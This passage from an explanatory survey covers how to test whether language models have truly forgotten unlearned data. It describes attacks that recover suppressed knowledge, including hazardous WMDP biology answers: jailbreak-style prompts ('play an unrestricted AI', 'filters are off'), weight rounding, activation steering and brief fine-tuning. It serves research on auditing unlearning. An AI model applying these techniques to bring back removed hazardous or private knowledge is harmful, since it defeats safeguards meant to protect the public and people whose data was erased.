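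A positive result can still mislead if the test supplied the answer, for instance through a hint in the prompt, or if the answer is easy to guess. To rule out guessing, the tester needs to give the same test to a control model that was never trained on the forgotten facts.

### Asking in a different way

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how well unlearned models withstand persistent questioning. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU, then trained it to forget two of the dataset's 200 authors. They used NPO, RMU and two variants of NPO: SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers.

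For each of the 40 questions about the two authors, a second language model wrote prompts in eight styles. Some told the unlearned model to play an unrestricted AI, some claimed its filters were off, and some asked it to complete an encyclopaedia entry. When a prompt failed, the second model rewrote it and tried again. A third model, fine-tuned as a judge, scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

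| Model | Forget quality | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| Original model | – | 87.5% |

The forget quality score showed almost no difference between the SimNPO model and a model never trained on text about the two authors, yet three quarters of the SimNPO model's replies leaked. With only 40 questions, that score is lenient. RMU had the highest leak rate and the lowest forget quality. Microsoft Research's blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) describes the finding as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

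Some replies are hard to explain unless the model still had the knowledge. The NPO model reproduced, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how the author Nikolai Abilov's writing reflects his father's artistic skills and his mother's expertise in sociology. It could not have guessed that wording. Other leaks are much weaker evidence. One prompt got the SimNPO model to say that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which it could have guessed from his surname.

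The judge also made mistakes. Al-Kuwaiti's parents were a florist and a game developer. The SimNPO model answered that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge gave this reply 0.739, far above the threshold. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the judge had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one correct answer.

A retrained model would show how many leaks come from guessing and lenient scoring, but Gupta and colleagues report no such model under these attacks. Without it, we can't tell how much of the original model's knowledge survived. If L is a leak rate, the surviving share is roughly

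$$\frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}-L_{\text{retrained}}}{L_{\text{original}}-L_{\text{retrained}}}$$

For NPO, this share would be 83% if a retrained model never leaked, 61% if it leaked half the time, and only 16% if it leaked 70% of the time. The mildest prompts, which add little more than "Based on your training data" to the question, already produced leaks 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so either the forgetting was extremely brittle or the judge was too generous in counting leaks. If the judge was too generous, even a model that knows nothing about the authors might be judged to leak 70% of the time.

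The leak scores of the four models were almost uncorrelated (between −0.02 and 0.29), which is some evidence against a high baseline of lucky guesses. If most leaks were lucky guesses, the same easy questions should leak from every model. However, random variation in the prompts and the judging could also explain the low correlations. The study therefore shows that some of the forgotten answers survived, but not that most did.

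Plain questions in other languages recovered far less. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and put them to all four models without adversarial framing. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) leaked. Here a reply counted as a leak if its word overlap with the correct answer was above 0.3, and the judge wasn't used, so the result doesn't show that adversarial prompts in English work better than translation. There is also no figure for the original model, which learned these biographies in English and might do badly in Hindi or Japanese too. All four models had a leak rate of 10% in German and 5% in Spanish, which looks more like a property of a few questions than an effect of the unlearning.

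#### A weaker result on the same benchmark

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* that special prompts made little difference on TOFU. They rewrote its questions as fill-in-the-blank questions with short answers, such as a parent's profession, so a model could no longer score by repeating the phrasing of a long sentence. They then compared plain questions with several kinds of prompt, on TOFU and on knowledge from pretraining. The table shows the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply in the right order.

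| Forgotten knowledge and method | Original model | Plain question | Told to obey | Given related examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TOFU authors, NPO (Llama-2-7B) | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 30 famous people, refusal training (Llama-3-8B) | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Harry Potter, Eldan and Russinovich's model (Llama-2-7B) | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

For the famous people, telling the model to obey was enough to undo the refusals completely. Chen and colleagues suggest that TOFU is easier because the developer has the exact text from which the model learned the facts. A model's knowledge of a celebrity comes from too many pretraining documents for anyone to collect. If this explanation is right, a developer can infer little about real deletion requests from success on TOFU.

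The Harry Potter model also shows how narrow a change can be. When asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts is, its answer was that no such character exists, but it identified Albus Dumbledore as the headmaster of Hogwarts when asked who Dumbledore is.

Chen and colleagues also asked every question 50 times, with each next word chosen partly at random. On the ten TOFU authors, the NPO model's average score was 0.25, but its best reply to each question scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.91 for the original model's best replies. Some of this increase is luck, since a model that knew nothing would also do better with 50 attempts, and the study has no never-trained control to show how much. An attacker would also have to know which of the 50 replies to believe. The researchers also tried automatically optimised prompts, but such prompts may themselves contain the answer.

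### Choosing an answer or writing one

WMDP's scoring program only checks which multiple-choice option the model gives the highest probability, so the model never has to write an answer. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice results with open answers for twelve unlearning methods, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and WMDP's biology questions. They scored each open answer by how well it agreed with the facts in the original model's answer.

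Multiple-choice and open-ended questions often gave different results. Models unlearned with NPO and RMU could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but differ clearly in their open answers. Methods that train refusals looked ineffective on multiple choice, as one would expect if the right answer often remains the most probable response other than a refusal. Their results on open-ended questions varied widely, and the best of these methods did much better there.

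Multiple-choice tests also missed some of the damage. NPO did about as well as RMU on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but far worse when the models had to follow written instructions or solve school mathematics problems in their own words. In one example, both unlearned models chose a wrong option on a hazardous question, which counts as successful forgetting, but produced nonsense when asked to write an answer.

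Open answers are more realistic, but multiple choice can be a stricter test of forgetting. The options include the right answer, so a model that can no longer produce "Trieste" might still recognise it. A low open-answer score is also informative only if the model still answers other questions properly. Gradient ascent scored zero on MUSE, but the resulting model failed to answer other questions properly too.

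### Storing the weights less precisely

Companies often round a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which engineers call quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this routine step can bring forgotten answers back. The simplest version rounds each weight w in a block to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

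$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where N is the number of bits per weight. Suppose that the largest weight in a block is 0.8 and N is 4. The step is then 0.8/8, or 0.1. If unlearning has moved another weight from 0.32 to 0.29, rounding turns both values into 0.3, and the change disappears. With 8 bits the step is only 0.00625, so the two values become about 0.319 and 0.288, and the change survives.

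Rounding is even more likely to erase smaller changes. If the weights are spread evenly between the steps, a change of a tenth of a step moves only about one weight in ten across a rounding boundary. The other nine round to the same values they would have had without unlearning.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books, with and without terms that protect the retain set. The methods with these terms left an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. On the Harry Potter books, the share rose from 13% to about 89% for gradient ascent combined with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

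The researchers attribute this to developers keeping the changes small to protect the model's other abilities. Common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, whereas the peak rate in ordinary training of Llama-3-8B was 0.0003. Retain terms limit the changes further. The explanation is plausible, but the arithmetic doesn't fully explain the effect. In the example above, the one weight in ten that crosses a boundary moves by a whole step, ten times as far as unlearning had moved it. The rounded unlearned model is therefore close to the rounded original but not identical.

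The experiment is strong evidence of suppression even without a full explanation. Simple rounding uses only the weights, so it can't add information about Harry Potter. More elaborate versions use sample texts to adjust the rounding, which would matter only if those texts contained the forgotten material. Some of the 21% may come from guessing or from related texts, and a retrained model would help to interpret it, but guessing can't explain a rise to 83%.

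#### When rounding recovers nothing

Rounding doesn't always have this effect. When Fan and colleagues rounded their WMDP models to 4 bits, the scores of those trained with NPO and similar methods hardly changed. Models trained with RMU or refusals became slightly worse at hazardous questions, but their general ability fell by more. Fan and colleagues point out that coarse rounding can make forgetting look better because the model gets worse at everything. They also found that unlearning on WMDP generally withstands rounding better than unlearning on MUSE.

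A rounding test can fail to recover anything from a model that quickly regains its former score. Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive unlearning requests on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. The forget set contained scientific abstracts and computer code. They then tried several ways to recover the knowledge.

| Test of the unlearned model | Accuracy on the forget set |
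|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 78.90% |
| No intervention | 0.00% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.00% |
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Paraphrased inputs | 0.03% |
| A standard jailbreak text before the input | 0.03% |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | 78.21% |

The 100 requests caused a general collapse, which Xu and colleagues class as catastrophic but reversible forgetting. A model in that state can fail tests on information that its weights still hold, so the results before the last row are weak evidence that the knowledge was gone. The last row isn't conclusive either, because the fine-tuning used the forgotten texts and may have taught the model some of them again.

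### Reading the activations

Someone with access to the weights doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from the activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer, a simple probe for whether Maran was born in Trieste or Gorizia computes

$$p(\text{Trieste})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot h+b)}}$$

The tester chooses the numbers a and b so that the probe works on some authors, then tests it on others. If it also works on those, the activations contain the birthplace in an easily readable form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it when answering. If the probe fails, the information may be at another layer, or in a form that this kind of classifier can't read.

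A probe can also predict a fact correctly when the model doesn't store it. Activations on a question about Maran encode her name, and a probe could learn that Italian-sounding names go with Italian cities. The same test should therefore also be run on a control model that was never trained on the facts about her.

#### Removed and residual information

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used probes to estimate how much information unlearning removes. Here, Y is whether an example belongs to the forget set. Let B be the original model's activations on the example and U the unlearned model's. The information in B then has two parts:

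$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{removed}}+I_{\text{residual}}$$

The residual part is what both models' activations reveal about Y, and the removed part is what only the original's reveal. To estimate the residual part, Goel and colleagues trained one probe on the last layer of each model. Both probes had to predict whether an example belonged to the forget set, and the training penalised them for disagreeing. Their average loss L gives

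$$I_{\text{residual}}\approx H(Y)-L$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before looking at any activations. If half the examples belong to the forget set, H(Y) is one bit. Two agreeing probes with an average loss of 0.59 bits would then give a residual of 0.41 bits. The table shows the results on TOFU for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Forget quality | Removed (bits) | Residual (bits) |
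|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

All these methods comfortably pass TOFU's forget-quality threshold of 0.05, yet the residual information after gradient ascent is about 200 times that of the retrained model. The retrained model serves as a control, because probes that only recognised the names or the wording of the questions should have worked on its activations too. The methods ranked in the same order for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

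The averages hide differences between individual people. For a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of the authors to be forgotten, the original model's probe gave a 95% probability that the question belonged to the forget set, and the unlearned model's probe gave 17%. For a question about Xin Lee Williams, another of these authors, the figures were 92% and 85%. Someone who had asked for their own data to be erased would care about their own figure, whatever the average.

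The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Removed and residual information should add up to the same total for every method, because the original model is the same, but the totals in the table range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Goel and colleagues also describe their estimate of residual information as a lower bound, so a high value is a warning sign, but information may remain even when the value is low.

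Recognising a forgotten author is also different from retaining facts about her. A model that refuses all questions about Maran has to recognise them, so its activations would contain membership information even if it no longer stored her birthplace. However, Goel and colleagues found that residual information correlates with the success of later attacks, including fine-tuning (between 0.60 and 0.71 for the three model families). So the measure seems related to recoverable knowledge, though it doesn't measure that knowledge directly.

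#### Swapping activations between models

Another test copies activations from one model into another while both process the same question. Suppose the unlearned model answers "Trieste" after receiving the original model's activations from halfway through the network. Its later layers can evidently still turn those activations into the answer. This helps locate the damage, but the copied activations may already contain the birthplace, so the result doesn't show that the unlearned model still stores it.

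Copying activations the other way, from the unlearned model into the original, has a different problem. If the original model then answers "Trieste", the activations may contain the birthplace, or they may contain only Maran's name, with the original model's later layers supplying the birthplace. *TULIP* (2026) raises this objection to earlier experiments in which the receiving model already knew the fact, and instead copied activations into a model that had never learned it. Beyond a certain layer, which varied between inputs, that model could turn the activations into the answer as well as a model that knew the fact. From that layer on, success shows that the copied activations carry the answer, but not whether the receiving model knows it.

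*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) investigated which parts of a network unlearning changes. In the key-value view, a feed-forward module computes v = Wk, where the columns of W are stored vectors and the numbers in k are coefficients that select them for each question. Unlearning might change the stored vectors, the coefficients or the attention modules. The researchers restored the original version of each part separately and measured how much of the forgotten knowledge returned. They tested ten well-known concepts per model, after unlearning with gradient difference or a form of direct preference optimization.

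They concluded that the apparent forgetting came mainly from changed coefficients near the end of the network, and that the stored vectors still held the knowledge. This agrees with the earlier example, where training reduced the weight r but left the stored birthplace s almost intact. But TULIP's result weakens the conclusion. Coefficients near the end of the original network may already encode its answer, so restoring them could produce "Trieste" even in a model whose earlier layers had lost the knowledge.

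Sharma and Trivedi addressed this problem more directly. When they put a single layer of the original model back into a model unlearned with RMU, its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 30% to as much as 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Because the restored layer may have supplied some of the missing knowledge, they also tried a change that used only the unlearned model. They computed the difference between its average activations on hazardous and on general questions, and removed that direction from its activations. This restored part of the lost accuracy, though how much depended on the unlearning method. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

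Chen and colleagues also did not need a second model. They added random noise to the name in a question, measured how the activations changed, and used the difference to strengthen the activity that depends on the name. One Llama-3-8B model had unlearned 30 famous people by gradient ascent. It scored 0.27 on plain questions about ten of them, and 0.02 when the prompt included related examples. Strengthening the activity raised the score to 0.54, compared with 0.79 for the original model. A tester with access only to prompts would have thought that the model had forgotten nearly everything.

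A retrained model can turn swapping into a measurement. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) first copies the retrained model's activations into the original, one layer at a time, and records how much the correct answer loses in probability. Call this loss Δ_ret. A large loss means that the original model's activations at that layer contain knowledge which the retrained model lacks. The researchers then repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's activations, which gives Δ_unl. The score for one question is

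$$\frac{\sum_l \Delta_{\text{ret},l}\cdot r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_{\text{ret},l}},\qquad r_l=\frac{\Delta_{\text{unl},l}}{\Delta_{\text{ret},l}}\ \text{limited to between 0 and 1}$$

The sum covers only layers where Δ_ret is clearly above zero. Suppose the retrained model's activations cause losses of 4 and 2 at two layers, and the unlearned model's cause losses of 1 and 2. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, and the score is (4 × 0.25 + 2 × 1)/6, or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean the answer is as hard to recover from the unlearned model's activations as from the retrained model's, and 0 would mean the answer is intact.

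This design controls for the possibility that the original model completes the fact by itself, because the original model has the same chance to do so when given the retrained model's activations. But the design requires a retrained model, which rarely exists outside benchmarks such as TOFU.

The results for RMU vary with the test. It left the least residual information in the audit by Goel and colleagues, and rounding didn't restore its lost answers in the tests by Fan and colleagues, but it leaked more than any other method under Gupta and colleagues' prompts. These results don't contradict each other, because the models differed and the audit measured recognition of the forget set, while Gupta and colleagues prompted for facts. RMU's low score in the audit is still surprising, because RMU pushes the activations on all forget-set texts towards one point, which should make those texts easier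 for a probe to recognise.

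## How little training brings the answers back

A relearning test trains the unlearned model again, whereas prompts and probes leave its weights unchanged and rounding changes them without training. The tester fine-tunes the model briefly on some text D, then repeats the questions about the forgotten facts. If the model answers "Trieste" again after a few training steps on text that never mentions the city, it had either kept the answer or guessed it.

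Here too, a retrained model serves as the control, and it gets the same extra training. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, require that the unlearned model gain no more from the training than the retrained one. The quantity of interest is then

$$\text{excess recovery}=s\big(\text{FT}(\theta_{\text{unlearned}},D)\big)-s\big(\text{FT}(\theta_{\text{retrained}},D)\big)$$

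where FT is the fine-tuning and s is the score on forgotten facts that D doesn't contain. If the unlearned model then gets 60% of those facts right and the retrained model 10%, the excess is 50 percentage points. Many experiments on language models measure only the first term. The result also depends on D, which can be anything from the forget set itself to text that has nothing to do with it.

### Part of the forget set

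In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU. RMU had lowered its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above random guessing. Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set raised it to 62.4%, though five texts can hardly contain the answers to a third of the test's 1,273 questions. The same fine-tuning raised a model unlearned with NPO from 29.5% to 47.4%, and a model trained only to refuse from 27.9% to 57.3%. By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than ordinary refusal training.

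Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, kept the answers they would test out of the relearning text. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a model of about 1.3 billion parameters, forget ten TOFU authors. For each author they picked one book, set aside every question and answer that mentioned it, and fine-tuned the model on some of the rest. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". GPT-4 had invented the second title, so nobody could guess it. Asked to name that book, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After training on text that mentioned only the first book, it answered "Le Petit Sultan" again.

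They did the same with Harry Potter, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The unlearned model had answered "Emily", but after relearning it named Hermione Granger again. In both experiments, the missing words returned in more than 70% of cases after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. More relearning did not always help, since the success rate on TOFU fell when the fine-tuning went beyond 40 steps.

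### Related public text

An attacker may have no part of the forget set, but can usually find public text on the same subject. Hu and colleagues took models that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous material and trained them on general background text that did not answer the test questions. They asked each model 70 questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. In a variant that trains only a small set of added weights, Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning, between 1 and 1.67 after each of three unlearning methods, and between 5.08 and 5.2 after relearning.

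These ratings probably mix recovered knowledge with a recovered ability to write sentences. In the example that Hu and colleagues print, the unlearned model's reply is little more than fragments of words, so a model that had only learned to write sentences again would also gain points. WMDP has no retrained model that could be used to separate the two. For RMU, relearning easily restored multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences about the same material.

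Their other experiment with public text is harder to dismiss. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat until it had memorised an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then removed the excerpt by several unlearning methods. For relearning, they used general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing nothing from the excerpt. They then gave the model the first halves of 15 passages of 80 words each. Its continuations matched the book much better than before relearning, especially when the excerpt had been removed by gradient ascent or NPO. The model could not have worked out the book's wording from general facts about the characters.

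### The retain set

The retain set excludes the forgotten examples by definition, and developers have good reason to keep training on it. Training on just ten examples from it raised Łucki and colleagues' RMU model to 61.6%, the refusal-trained model to 57.0% and the NPO model to 52.7%. With 1,000 examples, all three recovered fully. Łucki and colleagues call the examples unrelated information, which is slightly too strong, because a retain set for hazardous biology may include general biology. They also restored the RMU model to 64.7% without any training, by removing certain directions from its activations. They found these directions by comparing the model with the original, so this test also used some outside information, though not the answers themselves.

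Siddiqui and colleagues chose a setting where proper controls were practical. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 pictures in ten classes, and made them unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They picked unusual aeroplanes because a retrained model recognises typical ones anyway, so they could have learned nothing from recovery on those. The retrained model classified about half of the unusual ones correctly.

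Several unlearning methods brought accuracy close to that 50%. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the retain set alone. The retrained model stayed at about 50%, but the unlearned models rose to nearly 100% on pictures that were not in the fine-tuning data. When the 500 unusual pictures came from all ten classes, the retrained model's accuracy stayed very low, but many of the unlearned models again came close to 100%. Replacing the retain set with new pictures of the same kind weakened the effect somewhat, so pictures from the original training seem to be especially good at restoring accuracy. Rounding the weights restored none of the lost accuracy in these classifiers.

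This is the cleanest demonstration that unlearning can leave the influence of individual examples in a network, but it used small vision models and pictures chosen because a network has to memorise them. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for language models. They fine-tuned unlearned and retrained versions of Llama-3.2 on retain data, on forget data, and on both. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's extraction strength on TOFU, a score that is high if the model can reproduce the rest of an answer from its beginning.

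| Model | Before relearning | After retain data | After forget data | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| Gradient difference | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

The retrained model hardly changed, even when the extra training included forget data. That training was evidently too short to teach a model the answers, so most of the RMU model's rise to 0.755 must come from what was already in its weights. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports the same contrast. After fine-tuning on a random tenth of the forget set, extraction strength stayed low in the retrained model but rebounded sharply in the model unlearned with standard RMU.

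The effect of training on the retain data alone depends strongly on the unlearning method. The excess over the retrained model is only 0.037 for NPO but 0.26 for gradient ascent, where retain data restored more than forget data did. Gradient ascent had damaged the whole model, and the forgotten answers apparently came back as part of a general repair. The utility score was 0.384 after ascent, and training raised it to 0.671 with retain data but only to 0.548 with forget data.

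### Unrelated text

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) fine-tuned four unlearned models on ordinary web text. The models were versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unlearned with either RMU or LLMU, a form of gradient ascent that also penalises departures from the original model on the retain set. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored between 3.0% and 18.5% before the fine-tuning and between 65.7% and 72.7% after it, within about two points of the original models. Most had fully recovered after a tenth of the training.

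A score of 3% on questions with four options is far below chance, which means that the model mostly failed to name an option. Doshi and Stickland therefore also report accuracy on the questions that each model did answer. Zephyr-7B after LLMU got 18.5% of all questions right, but 68.9% of those it answered, compared with 66.5% for the original model. It still had the knowledge but often didn't answer, and training on the web text made it answer again. The RMU models were right on only 30% to 39% of the questions they answered, so the web text must also have restored their access to the answers.

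Xu and colleagues compared three sources of relearning text on a version of Yi-6B that had collapsed after 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent. They varied the amount of text relative to the size of the forget set. The original model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%.

| Amount of relearning text | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
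| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on a tenth of the forget set brought back more of the answers than training on the full amount of unrelated text. But this model had stopped working altogether, and any reasonable text would help it function again. Without a retrained model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 65.7% a model that had never seen the forget set would reach.

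### Nine facts and one shared number

It may seem odd that training on some facts brings back others. A made-up model with ten adjustable numbers shows how it can happen. The model has learned nine facts, and its score for the right answer to question i is

$$z_i=a_i+b,\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

Each of the nine facts has its own number a_i, and all nine share the number b. At the start, every a_i is 3 and b is 0, so the model gives each right answer with 95% probability.

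A developer now applies gradient ascent to all nine facts. The update for each fact lowers its own a_i, and all nine updates lower b, so b moves nine times as far as each a_i. To bring every score from 3 to −3, each a_i falls by 0.6 and b falls by 5.4. Each right answer now has a probability of 5%.

Then a tester fine-tunes the model on four of the facts until their scores return to 3. Training on each of the four facts raises b, so b rises by 4.8, while each of the four a_i rises by 1.2. The scores of the other five facts, which the tester did not train on, rise with b.

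| | b | a_i of an untrained fact | Its score | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| After gradient ascent | −5.4 | 2.4 | −3 | 5% |
| After relearning four other facts | −0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 86% |

The tester can also bring the forgotten facts back without training on any of them. Suppose facts about other authors also depend on b, so that ascent lowered their scores from 3 to −2.4 as a side effect. Training four of these back to 3 raises b by 4.32, which raises the score of every forgotten fact to 1.32, a probability of 79%. This is roughly what happened to the gradient ascent model that recovered on retain data.

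The illustration has a serious flaw, because its formula fits only facts that the model once learned. In the formula, b raises the right answer directly, so a model that had never learned the facts and also started at −3 would rise to 1.8 too. No shared weight in a real network could do this, since it would have to produce Trieste for one author and Lyon for another without the model having learned either. The earlier model with two weights is harder to calculate with but more realistic here. Its shared weight r multiplies a stored value s, so raising r does nothing for a fact whose s is zero.

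Hu and colleagues set up a similar case in a real model. They had Llama-2-7B memorise lists of English first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred repeatedly, then applied an unlearning method until the model no longer produced the pair. They then retrained the model on the same lists, each cut off after "Anthony". The model's loss on "Anthony" fell, as expected, but so did its loss on "Mark" after "Anthony", although "Mark" occurred nowhere in the retraining text.

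The pair came back more often when the model had originally seen it more often. After the longest relearning run, it returned in 100% of tests if the original lists had contained it seven times, 97% if five times, 23% if three times, and 0% if once. In terms of the nine facts, a weakly learned fact has a small a_i, so restoring b doesn't raise its score enough.

### Sentence form and subject

Hu and colleagues attribute the recovery to related text jogging the model's memory. In a further test with the name lists, they varied the relearning text. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in 100% of cases. Lists of women's names, which were the right kind of text but lacked "Anthony", did so in 20%, and gibberish in 9%. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish.

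Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) investigated this difference on TOFU in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget ten authors, then tested it on questions that ask for an author's full name given their birthplace and date of birth. They prepared two relearning sets. One contained the other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for full names in the same form as the test, but for authors outside the forget set.

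To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where d is the number of edits and the bars give the lengths. Questions in the same form had an average similarity to the test questions of 0.45, and questions about the same authors 0.23.

The set with the same form consistently brought back more names for all three unlearning methods in the study. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors restored nothing, however long the relearning lasted, even though they contain the names being tested. Questions about other people in the same form restored the forgotten names within a few updates.

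However, the two sets also differ in the direction of the question. The test and the questions about strangers go from a birthplace to a name, whereas "Where was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" goes from a name to a birthplace. Language models often fail to reverse a fact they have learned, and ROME's edits have the same limitation. So the experiment shows that practicing the same task matters more than mentioning the same person. It is less clear how much of this is due to wording alone.

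Yoon, Hong and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Training on questions in the same form pushed the weights in much the same direction as training on the test questions themselves would have, while questions about the same authors pushed them in a less similar direction. The researchers then divided each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is …") and the name itself, and computed

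$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{name}}}$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means the methods were suppressing the stock phrase more and more strongly relative to the name, presumably because all the answers share the phrase and each name occurs in only a few. The stock phrase corresponds to b in the nine-fact model. Training on questions about strangers restores the phrase, and the name then comes back too.

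Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that the subject of a relearning text matters less than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had concluded. In BLUR, the texts most relevant to the forgotten subject restored the most knowledge, but the sets of texts differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more training steps. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant texts disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as passages about Harry.

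That result is evidence against subject matter as the explanation, but it gives little support to sentence form, because the three Harry Potter sets were almost equally dissimilar to the test questions, with scores between 0.18 and 0.19. It seems more likely that this model needed only a little training on almost any text to bring the answers back.

### Four kinds of forgetting

Relearning doesn't always work, and Xu and colleagues use its failures to classify what unlearning has done to a model. Let E be the accuracy on a set of questions. They compare

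$$\Delta_u=E(\theta_{\text{original}})-E(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}),\qquad \Delta_r=E(\theta_{\text{original}})-E(\theta_{\text{relearned}})$$

Forgetting is catastrophic if Δ_u is large on the retain set as well as on the forget set. It is reversible if Δ_r on the forget set is close to zero. The table shows a run for each of the four combinations, with accuracy in the original, unlearned and relearned model. The gradient ascent runs used the forget set for relearning, and the run in the last row used only unrelated text.

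| Kind of forgetting | Unlearning run | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | RMU, low learning rate | 78.9 → 48.9 → 79.8 | 65.5 → 58.6 → 64.6 |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | The same, with a learning rate six times as high | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |
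| Irreversible, not catastrophic | Gradient difference on selected weights, 50 requests | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 |

Right after unlearning, both gradient ascent models have accuracies below 10% on the forget set and the retain set. Only relearning shows that just one of them could return to normal.

The boundaries are vague because Xu and colleagues give no cut-offs. RMU belongs in the first row only if a seven-point loss on the retain set counts as small. One of the runs they cite as reversible and not catastrophic, an NPO run, fell from 78.9% to 71.6% on the forget set and was at 71.2% after relearning, so relearning recovered none of the loss. Some relearned models ended above the original's 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning improves the model's internal organisation, but the models may simply have learned some of the forget set from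 the extra pass through it.

The last row shows the result a developer would want, but Xu and colleagues call it only "seemingly irreversible". The model lost 14 points on the retain set, a large drop given that unlearning is supposed to leave other knowledge intact. The tester also had only unrelated text to train on. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set always restored a model that had not permanently collapsed.

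### How far the model has moved

In the nine-fact model, the unlearned version lies close to the original. The distance between two models is the square root of the summed squared changes in their weights, here

$$\sqrt{9\times 0.6^2+5.4^2}\approx 5.7$$

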